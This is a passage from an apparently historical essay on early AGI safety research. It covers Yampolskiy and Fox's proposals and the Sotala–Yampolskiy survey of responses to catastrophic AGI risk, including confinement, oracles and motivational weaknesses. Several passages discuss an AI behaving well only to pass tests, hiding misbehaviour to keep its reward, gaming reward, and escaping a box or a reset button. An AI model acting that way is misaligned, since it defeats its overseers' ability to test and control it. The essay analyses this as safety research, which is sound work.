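MIRI also distrusted testing because an AGI, unlike a bridge, could behave well just to pass the tests, as could the AIs in Chalmers's virtual worlds. After 3,000 independent trials without a failure, an engineer can normally be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000, but only if the system behaves in use as it did in the trials.

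In 2014, MIRI thought that work on AGI safety was only beginning to move from philosophy to mathematics, with engineering still to come. By that account, "safety engineering" described a goal, and "philosophy of safety" would have been a more accurate name for the work Yampolskiy and Fox had done.

### Review boards and limits on AGI research

The *Topoi* article makes more concrete policy proposals. Yampolskiy and Fox called AGI research unethical unless careful safety design came first. They wanted research boards, modelled on those that review medical experiments, in which AI experts with ethical training would decide whether a project was narrow AI or might lead to AGI. Projects that might lead to AGI would face anything from supervision or funding limits to a complete ban. Yampolskiy and Fox also wanted to encourage research on safety mechanisms, as long as its own risks were proportionate.

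They offered two precedents. Universities had run institutional review boards since the 1970s, and these had managed to regulate experiments despite limited enforcement powers. In 1975 biologists met at Asilomar in California to draw up rules for recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different species. The rules set containment standards and prohibited some experiments, such as cloning dangerous pathogens. Scientists largely followed them even though breaking them might have given a competitive edge.

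Asilomar is the better comparison, because it dealt with danger to outsiders, whereas medical boards mainly protect study participants. But the biologists had advantages that AI researchers lacked. They could match each kind of experiment to a level of containment, and even use weakened bacteria that would die outside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the work, soon made similar rules a condition of its grants. A university board has no similar power over a company that pays for its own research.

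Review boards would also work only if they could tell narrow AI from research that might lead to AGI. Yampolskiy and Fox gave mail sorting and spellchecking as examples of harmless narrow AI, but these are easy cases. Sotala and Yampolskiy later acknowledged that the boundary may not be clear. A board would need to judge a method by what others might build from it in ten years, and ambitious researchers would have an incentive to describe their projects as narrow.

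Proposals to regulate AI for safety were not new. Hibbard's *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (2003) criticised the Singularity Institute for overlooking the importance of politics in creating safe AI. According to his page *SIAI critique*, the institute then asked for a draft regulation and he wrote one. John Fox, after decades in medical AI, also came to favour regulation, in his case of products. He had naively assumed that AI companies would accept a duty of care like that of drug makers, but found that they always put winning customers ahead of safety.

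### Robot rights

Yampolskiy and Fox also argued against giving rights to machines. They did not rule out rights for a machine with the characteristics that give humans moral status, such as the ability to suffer, but they advised against building one. In their view, machines that serve people should not feel pain or want freedom or social status, and it might be best not to make them look very human, in case people mistakenly treat them as persons.

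They also had a political reason. Software is easy to copy, so giving it rights designed for humans could destroy the institutions that depend on those rights. For example, if each copy of a program could vote, whoever owned the most computers could win an election.

The philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any morally relevant respect and would deserve similar consideration. Because people would have created these AIs, they might even owe them more than they owe a human stranger, as parents do their children. This contradicts the 2012 article less than it seems to, because Schwitzgebel and Garza also advise designers to avoid AIs whose moral status is unclear and to make sure users' reactions to an AI fit its actual moral status.

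They disagree mainly about what to do if someone builds such a machine anyway. Yampolskiy and Fox recognised that an AI modelled on the human mind might suffer, which would make some experiments on it unethical, but they did not say how people should treat it afterwards. If it were also too dangerous to release, its right to freedom would conflict with the case for confinement. Birhane, van Dijk and Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, reject robot rights for different reasons. They hold that machines are not the kind of thing that can have rights or be denied them, and that limits on machines matter more, given the harm machines do to marginalised people.

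### Who coined "AI safety"

A discipline's boundaries influence whom the public treats as an expert (*What Is AI Safety?*, 2025), so it matters who gets credit for founding one. According to the University of Louisville's *Q&A* with Yampolskiy, he coined the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. The Lifeboat Foundation's *Professor Roman V. Yampolskiy* names the Thessaloniki paper as the source of the term.

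Yampolskiy and Fox introduce "AI Safety Engineering" as their name for a new field, a proposal that goes back to Yampolskiy's 2011 paper. Similar, shorter phrases were already in use. Weld and Etzioni asked about "agent safety" in a 1994 paper, reprinted in 2009 in *Safety and Security in Multiagent Systems*, and Hibbard wrote about "safe AI" on the SL4 mailing list in 2003. In August 2011, two months before Yampolskiy presented his paper in Thessaloniki, Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute presented "Risk-Averse Preferences as an AGI Safety Technique".

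Yampolskiy's own wording also counts against the claim. In "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?", the other paper he took to Thessaloniki, he called sealed hardware a common theme "in singularity discussion forums". He reused the sentence almost unchanged in the *Topoi* article, but replaced that phrase with "in AI safety research". He had given a discussion from internet forums a name that academics could respect, since people do not usually describe common themes in a field they have just named.

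The name "AI safety" caught on later and for other reasons. *Alignment and safety part one*, a LessWrong post by a founding research director of the UK's AI Security Institute, dates its adoption to around 2015 and describes it as an effort to make concern about human extinction more respectable by including everyday problems, such as preventing self-driving cars from crashing. Safety engineers eventually adopted the phrase "AI safety engineering" as well. In 2018, Bragg and Habli presented *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* at the First International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering.

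## The survey of responses to catastrophic AGI risk

Yampolskiy collected other people's proposals for dealing with a superintelligence in "What to Do with the Singularity Paradox?", the longer of his two Thessaloniki papers. Over the next three years, this collection grew into the survey he published with Sotala, in which they reorganised the proposals and said which ones deserved more work.

### Five kinds of response

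Yampolskiy's paradox is that people fear superintelligent machines for being "too dumb to possess commonsense". His example is a machine ordered to make all people happy. It could kill everybody, since nobody would then be unhappy, or it could lobotomise people, operate on their faces to give them permanent smiles, or drug them every day. But a machine that did this would not necessarily lack common sense. It might know exactly what people meant and follow the literal order anyway, because its designers had built it to. Sotala and Yampolskiy later explained more clearly that an AGI could come to understand human values without sharing them, just as people can understand a rival's values and still disagree with them.

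Yampolskiy sorted the proposals into five categories:

- *Prevention of development* includes laws against AI research or faster processors, and Goertzel's idea of an AI that monitors the whole world. It even includes the bombing campaign of Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Yampolskiy thought that no ban could work without a world government to pass and enforce it.
- *Restricted deployment* means boxes and oracles, which he hoped would provide a little more time.
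- *Incorporation into society* relies on law, trade, religion or a human upbringing to make machines behave. He suspected the people who proposed this of imagining machines as too much like humans, and expected even a slightly intelligent machine to find every loophole.
- *Self-monitoring* covers Asimov's laws, Armstrong's chain of AIs and Friendly AI. He thought Friendly AI very likely to work if someone implemented it correctly, but nobody knew how.
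- *Indirect solutions* are the rest, such as hoping that machines will need people, letting them replace people, or merging with them. He considered merging feasible and likely to work, but feared that people might lose their humanity in the process.

He was not very selective about his sources. When discussing whether machines might need people, he mentioned the film *The Matrix*, in which machines live off human body heat, and experiments that supposedly show human consciousness affecting random number generators. He called these experiments peer-reviewed without adding that they come from parapsychology and that few scientists accept them. He did reject the idea as highly speculative.

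### How the survey reached a physics journal

In November 2012, Sotala, Yampolskiy and Muehlhauser, in *[draft] Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* presented a much larger version on LessWrong and gave readers a week to comment. They wrote that they had never met anyone who knew all the proposals, and had not known them all themselves. They described their comments as coming from an "SI-ish point of view", meaning the Singularity Institute's. They hoped to publish the paper in a sequel to *Singularity Hypotheses*, a collection of academic essays. After the week ended, they hid the draft to avoid annoying future publishers.

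Muehlhauser was no longer an author when MIRI released the text as an 82-page technical report in July 2013. Sotala wrote that he had done "the vast majority of it" himself. In the journal version, he and Yampolskiy thank Muehlhauser for extensive help throughout the writing.

The survey appeared in a physics journal, *Physica Scripta*, because of a meeting in Stockholm. On 17 March 2014 the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, which holds the journal's copyright, hosted a one-day event on emerging technologies and the future of humanity. The Kurzweil Library's *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014) lists seven lecturers, including Yampolskiy and Sandberg. Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute also spoke, and he explains in *The great downside dilemma for risky emerging technologies* (2014) that his article belongs to a series in the journal based on the talks.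 Olle Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology, organised the event and wrote the editorial, *Emerging technologies and the future of humanity* (2014).

The journal received the survey four weeks after the meeting and accepted it on 13 November. Sotala and Yampolskiy thank two anonymous reviewers, so the paper was peer reviewed despite the invitation. But it contains almost no physics, and its publication there reflects who organised the meeting more than physicists' interest in AGI. A correction published on 21 May 2015 (Sotala and Yampolskiy 2015, *Corrigendum*) replaced 33 entries in the reference list, all of them works by Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard or Yudkowsky, and changed none of the arguments.

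### How fast AGI might become powerful

Sotala and Yampolskiy defined a catastrophic risk as one that could seriously damage human well-being worldwide and kill ten million people or more. They saw two ways AGI could cause such a catastrophe. People might hand over more and more decisions until they could no longer replace the machines, or AGIs might suddenly become far more numerous or intelligent.

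The speed of this change matters for nearly every proposal. In a soft takeoff, AGIs surpass humans slowly enough for people to notice and correct mistakes. In a hard takeoff, an AGI takes effective control of the world within a few years or less. Goertzel and Stephan Bugaj had earlier used "hard takeoff" to mean one that takes months, but Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that even a few years might be too short for society to react.

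Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned that a takeoff could start soft and then become hard. Suppose that AIs do part of the work of AI research almost instantly while people do the rest at their usual pace. If people still do half the work, research can go at most twice as fast as before. If they do only one per cent, it can go up to 100 times as fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy put the speedup between these two cases at ninety-nine times, but this calculation gives fifty. Their warning still holds, because progress could look manageable for years and then accelerate abruptly when AIs take over the last few tasks.

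### Three classes of response

The survey sorts proposals into three classes instead of Yampolskiy's five. Societal proposals concern what people, companies and governments should do. External constraints, such as confinement in a box, restrict an AGI from outside. Internal constraints are part of the AGI's design, especially its goals. After discussing each group of proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy give their own opinion of it under the heading "our view".

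| Class | Proposal | Chief objection | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Societal | Do nothing | Requires confidence that AGI is remote, harmless, too early to work on, or welcome to destroy humanity | Unreasonable |
| Societal | Integrate AGIs into society | Some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values | Work on safe AGI first |
| Societal | Regulate research | One uncooperative country could defeat it | Support, but the best method is unclear |
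| Societal | Enhance human abilities | AGIs would probably outperform enhanced humans in the end | Could buy time |
| Societal | Give up the technology | Nobody has permanently given up anything so widely useful | Not viable |
| External | Confinement | Fails against a superintelligence and may create false security | Useful first line of defence |
| External | AGIs that police each other | Most of them must already be safe | A variant of internal constraints |
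| Internal | Oracle AI | Owners can easily turn it into an AI that acts | Stepping stone, not a solution |
| Internal | Fixed moral principles | Too ambiguous, or leave out much of what people value | Not adequate |
| Internal | Value learning | Hard to define and perhaps impossible to compute | Most reliable in the long run, if it works |
| Internal | Evolution or reinforcement learning | Good behaviour in tests may not carry over | Not workable |
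| Internal | Human-like AGI | A small difference from humans could change its values | Less reliable, perhaps easier to build |
| Internal | AGI "Nanny" that temporarily guards the world | Needs precisely specified goals | Some promise, may not work |
| Internal | Formal verification | A proof is only as good as its assumptions | Difficult, but worth attempting |
| Internal | Motivational weaknesses | Competitors have reason to remove them | Useful, but not enough alone |

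Sotala and Yampolskiy argued against doing nothing by comparing AGI with asteroids. Even if an asteroid threatens civilisation once every 100,000 years, a high estimate, the chance in the next century is only about 0.1 per cent, and people still think the problem worth studying. Sotala and Yampolskiy put the chance of AGI in that time considerably higher. They accepted that experts predict AGI badly, but took this as a reason to be unsure in both directions. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann had objected that ethical concern is scarce and should not be devoted to unlikely futures. The comparison only partly answers this objection, since it justifies having some people study AGI but does not show how many.

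Hanson had the most developed proposal for living with AGIs. He argued that young people could in principle band together and take retirees' wealth, but they don't, and law-abiding AGIs might treat humanity the same way. In reply, the survey quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark on Britain's working horses, whose number fell from more than three million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark wrote that there was always a wage at which the horses could have kept their jobs, but it would not have paid for their feed. But horses never owned property, and Hanson's proposal depends on people keeping theirs. Sotala and Yampolskiy's better argument is that much cleverer AGIs could respect people's property rights and still ruin them by persuading them to make one bad trade after another.

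Sotala and Yampolskiy gave less space to abandoning the technology. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had offered historical precedents for this, including China's retreat from seafaring in the 1400s and Japan's rejection of firearms in the 1600s. They pointed out that China now has a navy and that Japan fought in the Second World War. Anthony Berglas had wanted governments to outlaw more powerful processors and destroy existing ones, but he told Sotala and Yampolskiy he no longer believed this could work.

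### What they recommended for the medium term

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought five proposals were promising for the medium term: regulation, merging with machines, confinement, Oracle AI and motivational weaknesses. They did not expect any of the five to solve the problem.

Besides the review boards that Yampolskiy and Fox wanted, the survey describes a treaty proposed by the legal scholar Grant Wilson. An international body of experts would decide whether there was a "reasonable level of concern" about a line of research, and states would then have to regulate it or temporarily ban it. The treaty would be hard to enforce, since AGI research is easier to hide than a nuclear programme. Shulman suggested that AIs could be inspectors with full access to a country's secrets, because their designers could restrict them to reporting violations. This would be hard to arrange in time, as countries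 would need AI inspectors they could trust before they had worked out how to make AI trustworthy.

The economist James Miller argued that a race to build AGI might be dangerous even if nobody finished it, because a country about to lose might launch a nuclear first strike if it took the prospect of a rival's AGI seriously enough. Goertzel and Joel Pitt doubted that governments would act before an "AGI Sputnik", a breakthrough that convinced the public, and thought that full AGI might follow before diplomats could negotiate a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy supported regulation mainly because an arms race seemed to them one of the worst possible outcomes. That is a good reason to try regulation, but it doesn't show that regulation would succeed, and they admitted it might prove infeasible. They wanted the main response to be more funding for research on safe AGI.

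The survey describes uploading as the most promising form of merging with machines. Uploading means copying the information in a person's brain into a computer that then runs the person's mind. An upload would be easier to study and improve than a living brain, and it could run faster. A trustworthy research team of uploads running at 1,000 times normal speed would have 1,000 years to work on safe AGI for every year that passed outside, but it would also have enormous power.

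It is not clear that uploads would come before AGI. Yudkowsky argued that it is easier to learn the principles of flight and build a Boeing 747 than to enlarge a living bird until it can carry passengers. Sotala and Yampolskiy offered an analogy for the other side, in which someone who knows no architecture may find it easier to copy a sturdy house than to design one. The analogies lead to different conclusions because the first involves improving an existing thing and the second only copying it. A team building an upload would need only a copy at first, but the upload would have to be improved to keep up with AGIs.

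Uploads might also stop being much like people. Hanson expected employers to copy the best workers, and some workers to agree to be copied. Those who didn't mind being copied, or deleted as long as another copy survived, would soon outnumber everyone else. Sotala and Yampolskiy left readers to decide which of these changes would be bad, but they did not consider uploading a sufficient response by itself.

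Sotala and Yampolskiy recommended developing cheap, ready-made confinement software, so that a team that unexpectedly built an AGI could use it at once. They worried that such software would let careless teams believe they had done enough. They also recommended Oracle AI, but neither proposal would stop a less cautious team from building an unsafe AGI.

**Motivational weaknesses** are features that make an AGI easier to control without giving it better values. One is a high discount rate, which makes the AI care much more about rewards now than later. If a reward loses half its value with each day of delay, a million units in 30 days are worth less than a thousandth of a unit today, so the AI would give them up for a single unit now. This discourages long plots, but a series of short-term gains can still add up to a long-term change, and an AI that ignores the future might do lasting damage.

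Shulman proposed giving an AGI goals that are easy to satisfy. If an AGI got 99 units of reward for cooperating, the maximum of 100 for a successful rebellion and nothing for a failed one, it would rebel only if it were more than 99 per cent sure of success. With an unlimited goal, a successful rebellion might be worth billions of units, so even a tiny chance of success would be enough. The weakness is that the AGI has as much reason to hide misbehaviour as to avoid it, since people would cut off its reward only if they noticed.

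The computer scientists Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring considered a more extreme bargain, the "simpleton gambit", in which people promise an AGI everything it could want if it turns itself into a harmless simpleton. They found that many hypothetical designs would probably accept, given certain assumptions. This could get rid of a dangerous AGI, but people would also lose whatever they had built it for.

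### What they recommended for the long term

Sotala and Yampolskiy thought that, in the long run, people would need AGIs that were safe even when they acted freely. Value learning seemed to them the most reliable way to build such AGIs. A value-learning AI tries to work out what people want instead of starting with a fixed list of values.

In 2011, Daniel Dewey described an AI that starts with many possible accounts of what people want, each with a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as it learns more. It then takes the action with the best expected result across all of these accounts.

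Suppose someone tells a robot to clear out an attic that contains a box of old letters. The robot thinks it 90 per cent likely that the owner wants everything gone and 10 per cent likely that the letters are precious. Throwing everything out is worth 10 units in the first case and −200 in the second, so its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11. Clearing the attic but keeping the letters is worth 8 units in the first case and 10 in the second, so its expected value is 8.2. The robot therefore keeps the letters, although it thinks the owner probably doesn't want them. A robot that maximised cleared space would throw them away.

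People do not have one consistent set of wants for an AI to discover, because their desires change over time and contradict each other. They also have desires about their desires, like an addict who wants a drug but wishes he did not. Yudkowsky's answer was "coherent extrapolated volition", in which the AI would act on the wishes people would have if they were better informed and more like the people they wished to be. To calculate this, an AI might have to model everyone on Earth and how they would influence each other as they changed, and it would have to behave safely before it had finished. There may also be several reasonable ways to extrapolate people's wishes, with no objective basis for choosing between them.

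Goertzel and Pitt preferred to involve actual people. Their model was a method that had helped end apartheid in South Africa, in which people with opposing views explored possible futures together until they found one they could all accept. Sotala and Yampolskiy thought this would avoid the impossible calculation. But in a large group, anyone who stood to lose could block an agreement, and a hard takeoff would leave no time for discussion.

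The other long-term proposal was to build AGIs enough like humans to learn human values as people do. One candidate was LIDA, the computer scientist Stan Franklin's model of the mind, in which many small programs detect particular features and compete for the system's attention. Some could detect moral considerations, but the system would behave well only if the right programs won every time, even after the AGI had modified itself. Humans also have a poor record with power, and Sotala and Yampolskiy remarked that the "safe *Homo sapiens*" problem was unsolved too. They expected more efficient and less human designs to outcompete human-like ones.

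Sotala and Yampolskiy also recommended formal verification, because either kind of AGI would need some way to check that its goals survived its own changes. They cited Diana Gordon's later work, published under the name Diana Spears, and the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites part of itself only after proving that the change will serve its goals. Their main warning came from cryptography, where attackers had broken protocols that mathematicians had proved secure, because the proofs made assumptions that did not match the implementations. Surprisingly, they did not mention the obstacle from Löb's theorem that Yampolskiy had described with Fox in 2012, although it bears directly on machines that must approve their own successors.

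### How they chose and judged the proposals

Sotala and Yampolskiy do not say which databases and search terms they used or how they decided which works to include. Sotala said only that they had tried to cover every major kind of proposal and to find most of the individual examples. They also relied on their readers. In the journal version, they thank 47 people by name, and unnamed LessWrong users, for comments. Many of these commenters had made proposals that the survey discusses, including Goertzel, Hanson, Hibbard, Omohundro, Armstrong and Dewey.

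This was a sensible way to cover a subject scattered over blogs, unpublished manuscripts and conference papers, because the people behind the ideas could correct mistakes about them. No database would have recorded Berglas's change of mind. But it also favoured people already in the discussion. The survey usually gives critics such as Dennett, McDermott and the physicist David Deutsch, who denied that superintelligent AGIs would ever exist, only a sentence or two before a longer reply.

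The survey deliberately leaves out much of machine ethics. A footnote distinguishes two groups who worked on moral decisions by machines, one concerned with advanced AGI and the other mostly with applications of existing AI. The survey cites the second group only where its work seemed relevant to AGI, and omits most discussions of military robots because they deal with the special case of the battlefield. The footnote also mentions "AI safety engineering" as one possible name for the study of ethics for AGI.

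The restriction kept the survey to a manageable length, but Sotala and Yampolskiy did not apply it entirely consistently. They used trading programs, missile defences and sniper detectors as evidence that people would give oracles more control, so they thought existing systems were relevant to AGI. Engineers had much more experience with such systems than with any of the proposals for AGI. In another footnote, Sotala and Yampolskiy said they had not had time to take account of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which was published in 2014 after they had written the paper.

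Sotala and Yampolskiy did not score the proposals, but most of their verdicts on internal constraints depend on the premise, which they credit largely to Yudkowsky, that human values are complex and fragile, so leaving out even one could be disastrous. In Yudkowsky's example, an AGI that has every human value except novelty fills the solar system with minds that repeat a single perfect experience forever.

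If Yudkowsky is right that human values are fragile, fixed principles and rewards for good behaviour are hopeless, and value learning is nearly the only approach left. If an AGI that is roughly right about human values would produce a roughly good world, many of the rejected proposals look much better. Sotala and Yampolskiy recognised this for human-like AGI, saying its prospects depended on exactly how fragile values were. They attributed the argument for fragility to Yudkowsky and did not test it against any other.

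### Overlap between the classes

The survey classifies Armstrong's chain of AIs as an external constraint, whereas in 2011 it was classified as a form of self-monitoring. It moves Goertzel's monitoring AI, now called the AGI Nanny, from the prevention of development to internal constraints, though it also discusses the proposal under international surveillance. Merging with machines, previously classified as an indirect solution, is now a societal proposal.

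Some of these changes only affect labels, but they also show that most proposals need another one to work. Integration into society requires safe AGIs to enforce the rules on unsafe ones. A group of AGIs that police each other is useless unless most of them have good values, so Sotala and Yampolskiy did not count it as an independent proposal. Motivational weaknesses are part of the AGI's design, but they are meant to make a box or an off switch more effective. Even regulation requires someone to know which designs to permit.

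The classes are therefore better read as a list of requirements than as alternatives. Someone has to design an AGI with acceptable values, and everyone else has to be unable or unwilling to build a worse one. Internal constraints address the first requirement and societal proposals the second. External constraints provide time if the first is not met, but only while the AGI is not much cleverer than its guards. Sotala and Yampolskiy said that proposals could be pursued together and stressed that making only some AGIs safe would not be enough, but the survey's closing table only lists the proposals under their headings.

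### What became of the proposals

Häggström called the 2013 technical report obligatory reading for AI researchers and for anyone interested in the big questions about the future. His *An essential collection on AI safety and security* (2018) describes a later book of more than 400 pages, edited by Yampolskiy, with 28 chapters by 47 authors. Seventeen of the chapters were new, including one by Häggström on how an unfriendly oracle might get around a reset button, a precaution still under discussion. Another chapter dealt with AI-generated propaganda and fake news, an immediate problem outside the survey's subject.

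Value learning has grown the most, but in combination with reinforcement learning, which Sotala and Yampolskiy considered unworkable. Companies now have people compare a chatbot's answers, train a model to predict which answers people prefer, and reward the chatbot when the model predicts approval. Sotala and Yampolskiy's objection still applies, since a chatbot trained this way is rewarded for answers that people like, whether or not they are true. They expected reinforcement learning to fail once an AGI could get its reward against the will of its controllers, and the method's success with less capable systems does not disprove that.

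In 2001, Hibbard proposed training machines to recognise human happiness and then making that happiness their reward. He later withdrew the idea because a machine could earn the reward by altering people to be as happy as possible, even against their will.

Regulation has also advanced further than Sotala and Yampolskiy expected, partly because governments found a way around one of their objections. Goertzel and Pitt had argued that nobody could draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 avoids the question by presuming that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a crude measure but one that regulators can check. Sotala and Yampolskiy had also dismissed limits on hardware, along with the rest of relinquishment, but in 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, though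 to stay ahead of a rival rather than to stop AGI. Ten years earlier, the independent writer Gwern Branwen had argued that chip factories would be easy to regulate because they are few, expensive and impossible to hide.

Uploading has become much less important because general-purpose AI arrived while the emulation of a human brain was still far away, as Sotala and Yampolskiy had feared. Proposals that depended on a particular design for the mind, such as moral programs within LIDA, lost most of their relevance when companies built their strongest systems by training large neural networks on human writing. This approach does not fit the survey's categories well. Such systems learn a great deal about human values from that writing, but their designers did not copy the human mind, and a system can know people's values without sharing them.

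The survey has no headings for two of today's main areas of safety research. One examines the inside of a trained network to find out how it produces its answers, and the other tests models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before a company releases them. Sotala and Yampolskiy came closest to such testing with the test questions and "honey-pots" (tempting resources that an AI could reach only by breaking a rule) that the Oxford researchers had suggested.

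## The authors' ties to the Singularity Institute and other organisations

Sotala and Yampolskiy, who wrote the survey, had very different connections with the Singularity Institute, whose ideas they were judging. The institute paid Sotala to write papers, while Yampolskiy had a university salary and only brief or honorary links with the institute. Fox held a title at the institute but earned his living as a software architect. The three Oxford authors worked for Bostrom's institute, but each also wrote with Singularity Institute staff.

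### Yampolskiy's fellowship

In his profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that later funded some of his research, Yampolskiy writes that he was a fellow of the Singularity Institute in 2010 and a research adviser to it in 2012. Another list of his honours omits both roles but includes a 2015 visiting fellowship at MIRI, the institute's later name. He may have been a fellow twice. Danaylov was already calling him a visiting fellow in August 2013, so the 2015 fellowship cannot have been his first, and the list of honours starts in 2011, too late to include one from 2010.

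Yampolskiy presented his first papers on controlling a superintelligence at a conference in Thessaloniki in October 2011. If his first visit was in 2010, it came nine to twenty-one months earlier. That is the best date available, but it comes from Yampolskiy's own account, and his two lists differ on other dates. One gives 2018 for his post at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the other 2015, and they differ by a year on a fellowship at the Foresight Institute. A similar error could mean that his first visit came after the conference.

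Yampolskiy was probably interested in superhuman machines before he visited. He and Fox explain in a footnote that "artimetrics", a word he and a colleague coined in 2008, comes from "artilect", the AI researcher Hugo de Garis's word for an artificial intellect. De Garis's 2005 book *The Artilect War* was about a conflict over whether to build godlike machines. Yampolskiy had evidently come across the debate, though the borrowed word does not show that he was already worried about such machines.

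### How the Visiting Fellows programme worked

According to MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013), Michael Vassar, who then ran the institute, launched the visiting fellows programme with Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman. It began in June 2009. According to Salamon's *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (2009), 15 LessWrong readers spent that summer in a big house in Santa Clara, California, working on projects meant to reduce existential risk. From December 2009 the institute accepted fellows year-round. The LessWrong version of the call offered them work on decision theory and "other non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI", or on a website that helped people make their own forecasts about future technology.

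Salamon described the terms in another call, on 19 May 2010. Volunteers could stay from a week to three months "to learn, teach, and collaborate", and the institute paid for their flights, room and board. To apply, they emailed her a CV and a few sentences on why they wanted to come. Those who came that summer would also help at the Singularity Summit in August.

This was much less than an academic fellowship, which usually pays a salary for a year or more. A lecturer could fit it into a summer vacation without leaving his job. Yampolskiy does not say in his profile how long he stayed or what he worked on.

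Even so, a short stay could have a large effect. One participant from the first summer wrote that they left with a real understanding of existential risk and AI, "rather than just guessing". Sotala arrived in early April 2010 and got to know Yudkowsky well enough to sit with him while he worked on a book about rationality. Yudkowsky wrote faster in company, and on the first day he beat his record for words written.

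In 2010 the institute asked donors to support a list of academic papers, including one on containing a superintelligence. A conference accepted the resulting paper but never took place. The institute had hoped that visiting fellows would help write the papers on the list, but progress was much slower than it expected. Yampolskiy could therefore have heard confinement discussed as a research topic during his stay. He could equally have found it in Chalmers's article, which came out the same year. He knew Lampson's work on covert channels from computer security rather than from either of these sources.

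### What an adviser did

Yampolskiy's role as a research adviser was probably less important than the title suggests. In a 2013 appeal for more advisers, MIRI (2013) wrote that it had a few dozen volunteers, to whom it occasionally sent questions or early drafts. Often it wanted to know how experts in a field reacted to its writing, for instance whether the tone of a paragraph annoyed them, rather than to get technical advice. If Yampolskiy's role in 2012 was similar, he had at least as much chance to influence the institute as it had to influence him.

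The institute did not count Yampolskiy among its own researchers. MIRI's *September 2012 Newsletter* (2012) thanked eight people for their recent research, including Fox and Sotala but not Yampolskiy, although his article with Fox had appeared in *Topoi* four weeks earlier. MIRI's *Our Team* page did not name him in 2024 either, but it featured only four selected advisers.

### The other Singularity organisation

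Yampolskiy also received a $24,000 scholarship in 2012 from Singularity University, a separate organisation that ran courses on fast-changing technologies at a NASA research centre in California. He attended its graduate programme that year and won third prize in an app competition there. Goertzel (2010) found the two names confusing and added a note to *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* saying that the organisations were not affiliated. However, Kurzweil had founded the university and advised the institute, and Goertzel advised both.

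The only large payment between the university and the institute was for the Singularity Summit, which the university bought in December 2012. The institute put most of the money into a fund for researchers working on Friendly AI. According to Timelines, Fox welcomed the sale, writing that the Summit had always been "off-topic" for the institute and suited the university better. The scholarship is therefore not evidence that the institute supported Yampolskiy, and he received it after he had presented his Thessaloniki papers.

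### Fox and the *Topoi* article

The preprint of the *Topoi* article has "The Singularity Institute" above its title. It gives Yampolskiy's affiliation as the University of Louisville and describes Fox as a "Singularity Institute Research Associate". Research associates were not staff. *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, the institute's review of its progress in 2012, reports that the institute had added half a dozen of them since August 2011 and lists them separately from the researchers it had hired.

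Yampolskiy and Fox's papers still helped the institute's reputation. Its September newsletter announced that its fellows and associates had more peer-reviewed publications forthcoming in 2012 than in all past years combined. The count at the time was eight papers for 2012 and five for 2000 to 2011, and two of the eight were by Yampolskiy and Fox. Counting only papers by staff, there were four in each period. This gave the institute a good reason to put its name on an article by a professor it did not employ.

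In their acknowledgements, Yampolskiy and Fox thank Brian Rabkin and Michael Anissimov for comments, but no funder. Anissimov was the Singularity Institute's media director from early 2009 to January 2013. In their conclusion, they suggest that advocacy by the Singularity Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute may be why mainstream AI publications had slowly begun to cover the safety of advanced AI.

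Yampolskiy had published an earlier version of the article alone, so Fox's part in it is the best available test of whether a tie to the institute changed what Yampolskiy wrote. After Fox joined him, the aim moved closer to Friendly AI, the institute's own programme. But Fox may have changed the emphasis more than Yampolskiy's opinion, because Yampolskiy had already written favourably of Friendly AI in his other Thessaloniki paper.

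### Sotala's employment and the survey

The institute was much more closely involved in the survey. The 2012 review of its strategic plan lists Sotala as one of a few remote researchers working full-time on papers and other projects, and the institute made him a research fellow late that year. He did most of the work on the survey, so the institute paid for much of the writing.

The idea may also have come from the institute's director. According to *Luke Muehlhauser*, a biography on the Computer History Museum's website written while he was running the institute, he was developing "a survey of proposals for dealing with superhuman AI". He was still a co-author of the 2012 draft. In *Academic Papers*, Sotala lists the 2013 version as MIRI's technical report 2013-2. By then MIRI was calling Sotala a past researcher, yet the journal article of December 2014 still gives MIRI as his affiliation.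 Authors commonly name the place where they did the work.

The acknowledgements in Sotala and Yampolskiy show the same connections. Besides Muehlhauser, they thank Shulman, Vassar, Anissimov, Fox and Louie Helm, all of whom had worked for the institute or held a title there. They also thank Jaan Tallinn, who with Edwin Evans had offered to match up to $125,000 in donations to the institute in the winter of 2010–11. But the list also includes Armstrong, Sandberg and Müller from Oxford, and critics of the institute such as Hanson and Goertzel. Yudkowsky is not on the list, although many of the survey's verdicts depend on his view that human values are fragile.

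The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences gave Yampolskiy a $2,500 travel grant to speak at the 2014 meeting in Stockholm that led to the survey's publication in *Physica Scripta*. His connection to the journal was independent of the institute.

### The Oxford authors

"Thinking Inside the Box" is by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, who all had posts at Oxford when it appeared. Bostrom's *CV* records that he became a professor there in 2008, directed the Future of Humanity Institute, and ran the Oxford Martin School's programme on future technology from 2011 to 2014. Sandberg was a research fellow at the institute from 2007, according to the University of Oxford's *Anders Sandberg*. In April 2011, a joint abstract by Shulman and Armstrong (2011) gave Armstrong's affiliation as InhibOx, a drug discovery company in Oxford. He joined the institute later that year, although it had already published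 a report of his in 2010.

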